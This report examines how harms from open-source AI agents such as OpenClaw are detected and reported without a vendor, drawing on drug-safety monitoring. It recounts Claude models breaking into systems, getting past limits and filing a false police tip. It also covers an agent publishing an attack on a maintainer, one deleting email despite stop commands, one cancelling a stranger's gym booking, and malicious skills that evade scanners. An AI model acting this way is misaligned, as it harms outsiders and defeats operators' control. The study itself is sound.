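# Detecting harms from open-source AI agents that have no vendor to report to

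## What is missing when an agent has no vendor

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions, such as sending mail or running commands on a computer, with little supervision. The model itself only produces text, and a program around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools, carries out the step specified in the model's reply, and feeds back the result so that the model can pick the next step. This repeats until the model indicates that it has finished. The harness also holds the agent's memory and its permissions, which determine the mailbox, files and accounts the agent can reach.

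Many agents are commercial products. The company that sells one is its vendor, and a customer whose files the agent deletes knows where to complain. Other agents are open-source software, which anyone may download, change and run, usually for free. They can do the same damage, but there may be no company behind a free copy on a private machine, and reports of damage normally go through a company before they reach anyone able to act on them. Some of the practical problems of detecting harms from such agents are familiar from other fields, particularly drug safety, which has dealt with unreported harms and unknown numbers of users for decades.

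### OpenClaw

The best-known open-source agent is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that takes instructions through chat apps such as Signal and Telegram. Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it as Warelay on 24 November 2025, and after several name changes it became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, alter and share the code, and disclaims all warranty.

In February 2026 Steinberger announced on his blog, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would "move to a foundation and stay open and independent". Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised that the company would keep supporting the project. The OpenClaw Foundation, now an American non-profit, is a steward, meaning a group that maintains open-source software without selling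 it as a product. OpenClaw promised, when it announced the foundation, an AI that runs on the user's own machine and "answers to you and you alone".

Nobody knows how many people use OpenClaw. On 17 April 2026 it had 359,370 stars and 73,120 forks on GitHub, where its developers share the code. A star is a bookmark, and a fork is a copy of the code made by another user, who can then change it. Trendshift's *openclaw/openclaw*, a page on a tracking site, gives higher figures of about 394,500 stars and 87,800 forks, and lists 2,390 contributors. None of these counts shows that anyone ran the program. TechCentral.ie's *OpenClaw creator announces move to OpenAI* (2026) estimated 2.3 million downloads in January 2026, while the foundation reports 4.5 million new "claws" every week, apparently meaning new installations. Neither figure gives the number of users, because one person can install ten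 copies and a copy deleted after an hour still counts as a download.

### The parties behind one copy

Suppose a freelance bookkeeper installs OpenClaw on a rented server and connects it to her email and to Claude, Anthropic's language model. She also adds a skill she found online for chasing unpaid invoices. (A skill is an add-on, often written by a stranger, that tells an agent how to do a task.) One night the agent sends a threatening demand to a client who has already paid.

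At least six parties are connected to that email. The harness maintainers, here the foundation and its volunteers, wrote the program that sent it. The model provider, Anthropic, runs the model that composed it. The skill author wrote the instructions on how to treat late payers. The bookkeeper is the operator, the person or organisation that installs and runs a given copy. OpenClaw's developers intend each copy to have only one operator. The host is the company that rents out the server. The client is an outsider who never chose to deal with an agent and may be the only one of the six harmed by it.

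The cause could lie with almost any of them. Perhaps the skill treats every invoice older than thirty days as unpaid, or the model misread the ledger, or the harness lost a record from its memory. Perhaps the bookkeeper should never have let the agent send mail without her approval. The client sees only a rude email from the bookkeeper's address and will probably complain to the bookkeeper, who may apologise, switch the agent off and tell nobody. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that no single actor can see every sign of harm from an AI system, because the signs are scattered among providers, cloud companies, developers and the applications built on top. They are mostly concerned with commercial systems. The signs are even more scattered with an open-source agent, because several of the parties don't know one another and have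 no contract between them.

### Five things a vendor does

When one company sells the whole agent, it does five jobs that matter for safety reporting, often without thinking of them as safety work:

1. It receives complaints. Customers know its name, and it has a support address.
2. It counts users. Accounts and subscriptions measure exposure, the amount of use, without which nobody can tell whether fifty complaints are many or few.
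3. It keeps logs, so that someone can later reconstruct what the agent did and look for the same behaviour elsewhere.
4. It reports to authorities and to the people affected, because a law requires it or because it chooses to.
5. It fixes the product or withdraws it.

Complaints and logs serve different purposes, and having plenty of one does not make up for lacking the other. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, even though the services had professional monitoring. They add that some harms, especially diffuse ones, may be invisible to providers and deployers and come to light only if the people affected report them.

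### What a vendor's logs can bring to light

A 2026 case shows how much can depend on the logs. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four groups of actions that its Claude models took against the company's intentions during its own tests and internal work. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

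Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and performed example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid filling in forms. Late on 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide and used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the street in question. The page contained no description, and the model left the name and contact fields empty.

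Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026); Anthropic's note gives 8 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", though they had held the tip throughout. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department learned of the matter only when Anthropic called, then searched its records and found the submission among the spam.

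The delay was long, and it is hard to see who else could have ended it. The recipient had an anonymous message that looked like junk, and nothing in it suggested that a machine had sent it. If the bookkeeper's copy of OpenClaw had sent the same tip, the only record connecting it with an AI agent might have been a file on her server. She would have had to read that file, understand what had happened and call the police without being prompted.

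Anthropic also had the means to act on what it found. It shut down the testing process responsible, notified the agencies concerned, briefed the White House and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It also built a tool to block such actions. The tool stopped all the known cases when tested against them, a test that requires records of the original events.

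Even a company with excellent records can miss incidents when it searches them. A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had described four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found three of them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model read, wrote and did. That scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across the set in August while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth break-in there, dating from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and used Claude to review those. The review found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. Anthropic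 could make up for the first search's failure because it still had the transcripts.

This is close to a best-case scenario for a vendor. In the police affair Anthropic was both model provider and operator, so it had the entire record and no customer's privacy to consider. A company sees less of what its customers do, and Sidhu and colleagues note that logging user data raises privacy concerns. Disclosure also depends on the company's willingness. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, quoted in Bot Mutiny, found it "encouraging" that Anthropic had come forward voluntarily, and saw the episode as a reason for independent verification.

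### Three degrees of having no vendor

"No vendor" covers several situations, and in some of them part of a vendor's work still gets done.

OpenClaw's steward is a foundation that can accept bug reports and publish corrected versions, as it did with version 2.0, a large rewrite, on 30 August 2026. But the foundation cannot see how the software is used. According to a third-party guide, *OpenClaw*, the program keeps conversations, memory and skills as plain files on the user's machine and sends nothing to a vendor's service. The foundation therefore learns of a harm only if someone reports it. It also cannot recall the software, so it can only release a fix and hope that operators install it, which the owner of a fork may never do.

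An agent that uses a hosted model, one that runs on its provider's servers, involves a second organisation. At each step the harness sends the provider the instructions, the relevant part of the conversation and the result of the previous action, and the provider returns the model's reply. The text of the bookkeeper's threatening email would pass through Anthropic's computers on its way to the client. A provider could in principle search this traffic for signs of harm, much as Anthropic searched its transcripts. But the provider sees only the calls to the model, not their effects. The traffic might not reveal that the client had already paid, and the provider would receive the client's angry answer only if the agent read it. The provider can close the operator's account, but the operator can then connect the same harness to another company's model, since OpenClaw works with several.

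With an open-weight model, even this view disappears. The developer publishes the trained parameters, and an operator with suitable hardware can run the model at home. The harness, memory and model are then all on one machine, no model calls leave it, and the only record of what the agent did is whatever the operator keeps, if anything. The developer cannot take back parameters that people have already downloaded. Outsiders can observe only what the agent does to them or their systems, such as sending mail or visiting websites, and they may be unable to tell that an agent is responsible.

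The same software can also regain a vendor. The Chinese companies Tencent and Z.ai have announced services based on OpenClaw, and their customers have a firm to complain to. Whether an agent has a vendor therefore depends on the particular copy, so rules based on the product's name are awkward to apply. According to Sidhu and colleagues, existing regulations and standards give the main responsibility for monitoring to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy an AI system. When a copy runs at home on an open-weight model, the deployer is a private individual, who may or may not be legally required to report anything.

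### Incidents and near misses

A reporting system also has to define what people should report. An incident is, broadly, an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm, while a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The two best-known public collections distinguish incidents from near misses differently.

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which accepts submissions from the public, defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) gathers cases from news articles, uses a stricter definition. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure;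 violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment.

The clearest difference is that the AIID's definition includes near misses, while the OECD's covers only harm that has occurred and puts events that might have led to harm in a separate category, hazards. The AIID also requires only an allegation that implicates an AI system, whereas the OECD's phrase "leads to" requires a causal link, which is difficult to establish when the only log is on a stranger's laptop. The Philadelphia tip wasted no detective's time and accused nobody by name, so it could pass as a near miss under the AIID's definition but would be hard to count as an incident under the OECD's.

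Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether the same failure recurring across many separate deployments counts as one incident or many. This matters a great deal for software that people copy freely, because a faulty skill on ten thousand machines could count as one event or ten thousand, which would change any comparison between agents. They also observe that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that no widely adopted system does this for AI. The gap is probably widest for agents that people run at home. If an operator stops the agent just in time, there is no victim or complaint, and the operator has little reason to report it to anyone.

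### Medicines as a comparison

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects after they go on sale. It exists because trials before approval involve too few people, over too short a time, to reveal every rare or slow harm, and because the first to notice such a harm are usually patients, doctors and pharmacists, who don't work for the manufacturer. Regulators therefore collect spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited accounts of suspected harm from anyone, and in many countries people can send these straight to the authorities. Researchers have spent decades studying how many harms go unreported, what moves people to report, and how to detect a real danger from reports when nobody knows how many people took the drug. Anyone who wants to monitor OpenClaw faces the same questions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025)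 recommended adverse event reporting for AI on the ground that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. The comparison with medicines is limited because a medicine has a manufacturer with legal duties, and sales figures give at least a rough idea of its use. A patient can also usually read the drug's name on the box, while the bookkeeper's client may never learn that an agent wrote the email.

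## Three OpenClaw incidents and how they became known

Despite these obstacles, a few incidents involving OpenClaw became public in 2026. One agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Another started deleting its operator's email and continued after she told it to stop. A third removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class. None did grave damage. The people involved left enough of a record to trace each case from the event to the news coverage.

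### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Outsiders propose changes to such projects through pull requests, which a maintainer can merge into the code or close. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened one for a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed it. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his series of blog posts, explains that he had written up the improvement as an exercise for newcomers, and had spent longer on the description and measurements than the change itself would have taken him. Matplotlib also requires a human to be involved in new code contributions.

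The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, responded with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The AI Incident Database dates the attack to 11 February.

Shambaugh saw the post because the link appeared in his own project's discussion. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a short notice that borrows the title of Shambaugh's post, points out that the account's profile had the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji customary among OpenClaw users. Shambaugh had experimented with a coding agent on his own computer and had been following OpenClaw's spread, so he understood that the post was not the work of an obsessive human who might come after him. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers' files, and he had time to write a long public reply that same day. He calls himself "a uniquely well-prepared first target"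 and warns that the next thousand people won't be ready.

Shambaugh had no support desk to write to, so he told the public. He asked his readers for ways to reconstruct what the agent had been doing, and one of them, Robert Lehmann, sent a spreadsheet showing how to extract its activity from GitHub. Shambaugh used the method to collect fuller data, which he published. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and had posted the attack eight hours in. He could find this out only because GitHub shows its users' activity to everyone. Outsiders could not download a comparable record for an agent that spent three days sending emails.

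Shambaugh takes the 59 hours as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. They make it very unlikely that a person typed each step. But a single instruction to retaliate against critics, given before or during the run, would have left the same pattern, and Shambaugh accepted at the time that the operator might have ordered the attack. A breakdown by time of day didn't help settle the question, because the agent was mostly reacting to other people and the figures reflected when American users were awake.

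The agent's own statements were no better as evidence. In one comment it wrote both that its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers and that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh advised against giving the comment much weight. Commenters on his post reported that strangers had meanwhile filled the agent's pages with text meant to manipulate it, so its behavior after the story spread is a poor guide to how it behaved before.

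The technology site Ars Technica ran an article containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written, then withdrew it and admitted that an AI tool had generated them. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked to its blog rather than his.

### What became known about the operator

Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, and to prove ownership by posting an agreed key from one of the agent's accounts. He particularly wanted the history of SOUL.md, the file where OpenClaw keeps a plain-English description of the agent's personality. Both the operator and the agent can edit this file.

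Someone came forward anonymously in mid-February with a statement, which The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* summarises. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, and had its own accounts. On the operator's instructions, it had set up scheduled tasks to check for mentions on GitHub, find projects, write code and open pull requests. Most of the operator's messages were as short as "Respond how you want."

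According to the same statement, the operator neither prompted the attack nor read it before it appeared. When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator apologized to Shambaugh in the statement but did not make clear why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh believes the attack was unplanned. He guesses that the operator saw the story spreading and found the experiment too interesting to end.

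The operator also published the SOUL.md file. It told the agent that it was a "scientific programming God" and that it should have strong opinions, not stand down, and champion free speech. The only rule was not to be an asshole or leak private things. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it contained none of the usual tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. A search for malicious configurations would probably have missed it. But the agent could rewrite the file, so the published copy does not show who wrote each line or whether the text was the same on 11 February.

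None of the published accounts identifies the model that wrote the attack or the version of OpenClaw. The operator switched among several models from different providers, so each provider held only part of the conversation. The Decoder says this was to keep any one company from seeing everything the agent did. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) quotes Shambaugh describing the same effect, but without the claim about motive.

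The operator deleted the machines that held the best evidence. Slashdot reports that both the virtual machine and the rented server are gone, and that the agent would "cease all activity indefinitely", according to its GitHub profile. Nobody can check the operator's story against a log, whereas Anthropic could repeat its search for break-ins because it had kept the transcripts. The remaining evidence is the public trail on GitHub, which Shambaugh asked the site to preserve, and one person's anonymous account of events.

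### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue's job as director of alignment at Meta is to make AI systems do what people intend. That same month, she connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and told it to ask for her approval before acting. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), dated 23 February, describes how the agent tried to delete her emails anyway and continued despite repeated commands to stop. She could not stop it from her phone. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini," she wrote, referring to the desktop computer running the agent, where she shut it down.

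According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction during context compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent working through a large mailbox soon exceeds the limit. The harness then replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "confirm before acting", the model proceeds without it. This explains why the agent didn't get approval, but not why it ignored the commands that came later. The harness may have passed those commands to the model as ordinary messages instead of using them to block the next action, but the entry doesn't establish whether it did.

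Yue was the operator, the victim and the witness. She noticed the problem because she was following the agent's messages as it worked, and she described it on X. Business Insider then reported it, and that is the only article in the database about the incident. Its entry was not added until 18 June, almost four months later. The entry doesn't include the model or the version of OpenClaw, and the diagnosis is Yue's own.

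If her diagnosis is right, any operator with a big enough mailbox could lose an instruction in the same way, and the cause is in the harness, where the maintainers could do something about it. But they would want to know how often it happens and with which settings, and they can't learn that from a single post on X. Other operators may well have had the same experience, recovered what they could from the deleted-items folder and uninstalled the program, but the press would not have covered it if they were, say, accountants.

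### The gym waiting list

Andrew Bird lives in Melbourne and works for an Australian company that sells AI products to businesses. He built an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because popular classes at his gym filled up fast and he was tired of refreshing the page. He describes this in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, a post on the website of the software company Affinda. The story reached a wide audience on 10 August 2026 through the Australian broadcaster ABC.

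TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) relays ABC's account, in which Bird asked an agent running on OpenClaw to get him into a class. The agent found that the booking system would accept reservations well before the normal window opened, and used this to book places. For another class, Bird was fourth on the waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The booking system did not properly check who was entitled to change a booking, so when the agent tried cancelling the place of the first person on the list, it worked. The agent then told Bird that he had moved from fourth to third. Alarmed, he asked it to undo the change, but it replied that it couldn't add the person back.

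Sources disagree about when the event happened. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026) dates it to 30 April. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) dates it to 10 August, the day of the press coverage. Sharma's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026) places it a week before Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations, which would make it late July. April seems most likely, because Bird had written about the episode well before ABC did. If so, more than three months passed between the event and the headlines, although a public website carried a description of it for at least part of that time.

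The gym story had interested few people in the spring, and the delay may have ended mainly because of other news. By August, as TechSpot notes, reports that OpenAI's models had hacked into another company during testing had drawn attention to agents that break into systems.

Bird learned of the cancellation because the agent told him. If it had reported only that he was now third, he might have assumed that somebody had dropped out. The agent's messages are also the main evidence, and Bird supplied them. The BBC report *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* (Tidy, 2026) quotes from Bird's post, in which he called the agent's tone surreal. Bird declined a BBC interview and has deleted the post without explaining why. The database's entry lists two reports, his post and ABC's article, and he is the source for both. The booking company's records could confirm the story, and perhaps Anthropic's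 could too, but neither company has made them public.

The reporting does not reveal whether the gym ever fixed the fault, according to *This is going to hurt part 4 security at machine speed*, a blog post by the software company Conduction. Gupta (2026), in *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security*, writes that the member who lost their place has not spoken publicly and that no formal complaint has come to light. Neither Gupta nor Sharma mentions a warning to the gym or an apology to the member.

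### The three cases compared

| | MJ Rathbun | Yue's inbox | Gym waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the AI Incident Database | 11 February 2026 | 23 February 2026 | 30 April 2026; other accounts differ |
| Person harmed | Shambaugh, an outsider | Yue, the operator | A gym member, an outsider |
| Who noticed | The person harmed | The operator | The operator, from the agent's message |
| Route to the public | His own blog, then the press | Her post on X, then the press | A company website, then ABC |
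| Evidence left | GitHub activity, the attack itself, a copy of SOUL.md | Yue's account | The agent's messages, as Bird relayed them |
| Operator | Anonymous | Yue | Andrew Bird |
| Model | Several; unclear which one wrote the attack | Unknown | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| OpenClaw version | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Response | Operator shut the agent down after six days | Yue shut the agent down | Bird tried to reverse the cancellation and failed |

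These accounts omit the version numbers of the code running in February and April, so nobody can tell from them whether version 2.0, the August rewrite, removed the cause of any of the three incidents. A drug regulator would have the same trouble with a report that named a medicine but not the dose or the batch.

The operators also differed in how much they revealed, and the one whose agent harmed only herself was the most open. Yue told the story under her own name, as a joke at her own expense. MJ Rathbun harmed someone else, and its operator stayed anonymous and destroyed the machines. Bird's agent also harmed someone else. He first published under his own name, then took the post down and declined to discuss it. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but operators have a reason not to report that their agent harmed a stranger, because the admission could have legal consequences.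 Gupta writes that none of the parties in the gym case is clearly liable under Australian law, but cites no authority for this, and a cautious operator would not rely on it.

### Who gets heard

The three cases might suggest that such incidents surface only when the victim or the operator is technically skilled or well known. Shambaugh maintains a scientific software library, Yue directs alignment work at one of the largest technology companies, and Bird works for an AI firm.

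Of the three, only Yue could be called well known. Shambaugh counts himself among the "common people" who used to be spared this kind of attack, and Bird was not a public figure. But all three had somewhere to publish and readers who understood what they were describing. Willison posted a notice about Shambaugh's post on 12 February, the day after the attack.

Technical skill helped them in different ways. Shambaugh needed it to recognise an agent and to reconstruct its movements. Yue could see her emails disappearing without it, but she could hardly have attributed this to context compaction, and could have reported little more than that the program had malfunctioned. Bird needed very little, because the agent explained the fault in the booking system to him.

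Novelty also helped these incidents become known. Shambaugh presented his case as the first of its kind, and news reports called the gym booking Australia's first known autonomous cyberattack. Newspapers will be much less interested in the tenth agent that cancels a stranger's booking. If incidents become known mainly through the press, the number of known incidents could level off or even fall while the actual number rises.

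Three publicised incidents cannot show what the unpublicised ones look like, which is a serious objection to drawing any conclusion about skill from these cases. Suppose OpenClaw agents had caused 1,000 incidents, 900 of which involved technically skilled people because such people were the first to install it, and every incident had the same 1-in-300 chance of reaching the press. About three would become public. The chance that three such incidents all involved skilled people would be about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), even though skill made no difference to publicity.

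Suppose instead that there had been 10,000 incidents, that only 300 of them involved skilled people, and that the press reported one in a hundred of those 300 and none of the others. About three incidents would again become public, all involving skilled people. These numbers are invented, but the three known cases fit both scenarios equally well. There may have been a modest number of incidents in which most victims and operators were experts, or ten times as many, nearly all involving people whose cases never become public.

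The first possibility is plausible, because OpenClaw was still new in February 2026 and installing it took some confidence with computers. A coding agent that sends its work to programming projects will also mostly annoy programmers. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to find incidents by some means other than publicity, such as questioning a random sample of operators.

The content of the accounts is better evidence than the count. Shambaugh lists what he knew beforehand and what it allowed him to do, and a person without that knowledge is unlikely to have produced the same record. This supports the narrower claim that skill improves the quality of a report about an agent. It remains unclear how much skill affects whether a report appears at all.

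Some incidents on the AI Incident Database's OpenClaw page became known through routes other than personal stories. The page lists malicious skills, a type of add-on, which security researchers found by examining the skills themselves. It also lists a July 2026 campaign in which suspected China-linked hackers used agents built on OpenClaw and another framework, Hermes, to enter Taiwanese government systems. The hackers reportedly took more than 2,564 personnel records, and Taiwan later confirmed an AI-assisted campaign from overseas without attributing it to China. Professionals had reason to investigate these cases, but nobody is employed to investigate a harm such as losing a place in a fitness class.

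### The person on the waiting list

Of the people harmed, only the gym member has said nothing in public, and they may not know that anything happened. The member could have seen that their name, previously first on a list, was gone. The system may also have sent a cancellation notice. The member might have suspected a mistaken tap on the phone, a software fault or a decision by the gym's staff, but another customer's AI assistant would not have been an obvious explanation.

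Asking the gym might not have revealed that an agent made the cancellation. If the gym's system recorded who cancelled the booking, staff might have traced it to Bird's account. But an agent that books classes for someone normally acts through that person's account, so its requests look like the person's own unless something in the traffic identifies the agent. The gym would then have seen what appeared to be one customer removing another from the list, and would have had no reason to report it to an AI incident database. Only Bird and his agent's records could have shown that an agent was responsible.

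Even the publicity may not have reached the person affected. Gupta, Sharma and TechSpot do not name the gym, so a member who read their articles would learn that this had happened to somebody in Melbourne but could not tell who. The loss was also small, and it was uncertain because the first person on a waiting list may still not get a place. Few people would make enquiries over that, and a system that depends on complaints will miss such losses even if thousands of people suffer them.

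Shambaugh, by contrast, could readily tell that an AI agent had targeted him, because the attack named him, the agent posted the link where he would read it, and its website and profile showed what it was. But he could not find out who operated it. The operator volunteered a statement but did not give a name. Shambaugh has since called for rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to their operators, with platforms required to enforce them.

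Most outsiders probably fall somewhere between these two. The bookkeeper's client blames the bookkeeper for the rude email, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police sat among their spam. Such people can describe the harm accurately but report it as a quarrel with a bookkeeper or a hoax, so a search for harms caused by AI agents may miss their complaints even when they are on record.

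## Malicious skills and exposed installations found by scanning

Security researchers can look for problems without waiting for complaints. They can download the skills that strangers publish for OpenClaw and check them for hostile instructions, and they can scan the internet for copies of the program that outsiders can reach. Both kinds of search began in January 2026, and both found far more cases than the few personal accounts that later became public.

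### How the malicious skills worked

ClawHub is OpenClaw's public registry of skills. Each skill is a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions, called SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. The agent follows the instructions with whatever access its operator has given it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill, and nobody verified their identity.

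Around the end of January, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. All but six of these appeared to belong to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Koi wrote up the audit in the voice of an OpenClaw agent that had helped with it, but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding.

A ClawHavoc skill posed as a useful tool, such as a YouTube summariser or a cryptocurrency wallet tracker. Its documentation had a "prerequisites" section listing another program that the skill supposedly needed to work. Windows users had to download an archive locked with a password, which kept antivirus software from scanning the contents. Mac users had to copy a command from a website and paste it into their terminal. The command fetched a script, which then fetched the malware.

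Koi identified the Mac malware as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can buy on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, documents, the keys programmers use to log in to servers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. A few skills outside the campaign worked without an extra program. One, disguised as a weather tool, read the agent's own configuration file and sent the contents to an outside address.

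The fake prerequisite was the most common trick. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found it in 607 of the 703 malicious skills it classified from public ClawHub repositories. The paper describes most of the sample as conventional malware delivered in a new way.

### Why the estimates range from 17% to 0.16%

*Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* (2026), from the antivirus company Bitdefender, estimated that around 17% of the skills it analysed in the first week of February were malicious, but did not give the number analysed. The AI Incident Database's entry on these skills repeats the estimate. Other scans found much lower shares.

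In *Technical Report*, from the security company Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) used language models and fixed rules to flag suspect skills, then confirmed some by hand. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), an academic study, covered several public registries. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) translated each skill's instructions into program-like steps so that software could trace, for example, a private file from the step that reads it to the step that sends it away. They also ran the suspect skills in isolation and reviewed the results by hand. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) published the ClawHub registry's own verdicts, almost all of which came from a language model.

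| Scan | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, first week of February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | About 17% |
| Koi, around 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 3 February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koi, update of 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User*, published in February | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
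| Zhao and colleagues, 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

Part of the fall comes from ClawHub's growth. It held more than twenty times as many skills in April as in Koi's first audit, so a similar number of malicious ones made up a much smaller share. The share also depends on the standard of proof. The Snyk team flagged 534 skills, 13.4% of its sample, for at least one critical problem. It counted only the 76 it had confirmed by hand and had no time to check the rest, so its 1.9% is a minimum.

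The number of skills a scanner flags can greatly overstate the number that are malicious. When Zhao and colleagues first tested their scanner on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, about 80% of the skills it flagged were malicious. On the real registry it flagged 2,473 skills, but only 627 of those, about one in four, were confirmed as malicious. This drop is expected where malicious skills are rare, because even a low false-alarm rate among tens of thousands of harmless skills produces more false alarms than real finds.

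Attackers also complicate the count by publishing the same skill many times under slightly different names. Two accounts were responsible for 552 of the 627 skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed. Antiy CERT, the emergency team of a Chinese security company, attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. Counting malicious skills helps estimate how likely a user is to come across one, but it is a poor way to estimate the number of attackers.

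Some papers also repeat figures without the registry size they were based on. *SkillGate* (2026) describes the 1,184 malicious skills as roughly 20% of those listed, while *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites the network company Cisco for the same 20% with a count of just over 800. At 20%, the registry would hold about 5,900 skills by the first count and about 4,000 by the second, but Koi counted more than 10,700 when its own total of malicious skills reached 824. Someone probably divided a later count of malicious skills by an earlier registry size.

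### How the registry responded

ClawHub soon began scanning every skill. OpenClaw announced that it would send each new one to VirusTotal, which pools the results of dozens of antivirus programs and uses a language model to describe what the skill does. ClawHub would approve skills that looked harmless, put a warning on suspicious ones, block downloads of malicious ones, and rescan every skill daily. OpenClaw said this was "not a silver bullet", since plain-language instructions to do something harmful don't match any virus signature.

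Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five hostile skills that the registry had not blocked between February and May. One had its malicious command at the top of a file, followed by 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. Another security company had exposed this skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

A second skill offered financial advice. Each time someone used it, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from an outside website and recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, so checking the skill at publication could not show what it would later recommend. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

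In June the registry added a check before publication. A language model now uses the results of three scanners and the publisher's history to classify each skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, found that the scanners rarely agree. Of the skills flagged by any scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions, flagged only 14.

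The three tools look for different things, so this doesn't necessarily mean that any of them is bad. But the results depend heavily on which tool a registry trusts. A skill can also be labeled "suspicious", as 37.8% were, without being malicious. For example, a Roku TV controller by a known OpenClaw maintainer got this verdict because it included ways of sending commands that its description did not adequately disclose.

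Users can also report a skill, and an early version of the rules automatically hid any skill with more than three separate reports. But OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* limits these reports to unsafe or misleading listings. Flaws in a skill's own code should be reported to its publisher, since ClawHub does not maintain or patch other people's code. If the bookkeeper found that her invoice skill treated paid bills as overdue, she would have to report it to a stranger who might never answer.

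### What an internet scan can detect

OpenClaw has a control page that the operator opens in a browser. By default, only the machine running the program can reach the page, through a numbered channel called a port. The project's documentation recommends an encrypted connection for reaching it from elsewhere, but some operators put the page directly on the public internet, either deliberately or by misconfiguring a rented server.

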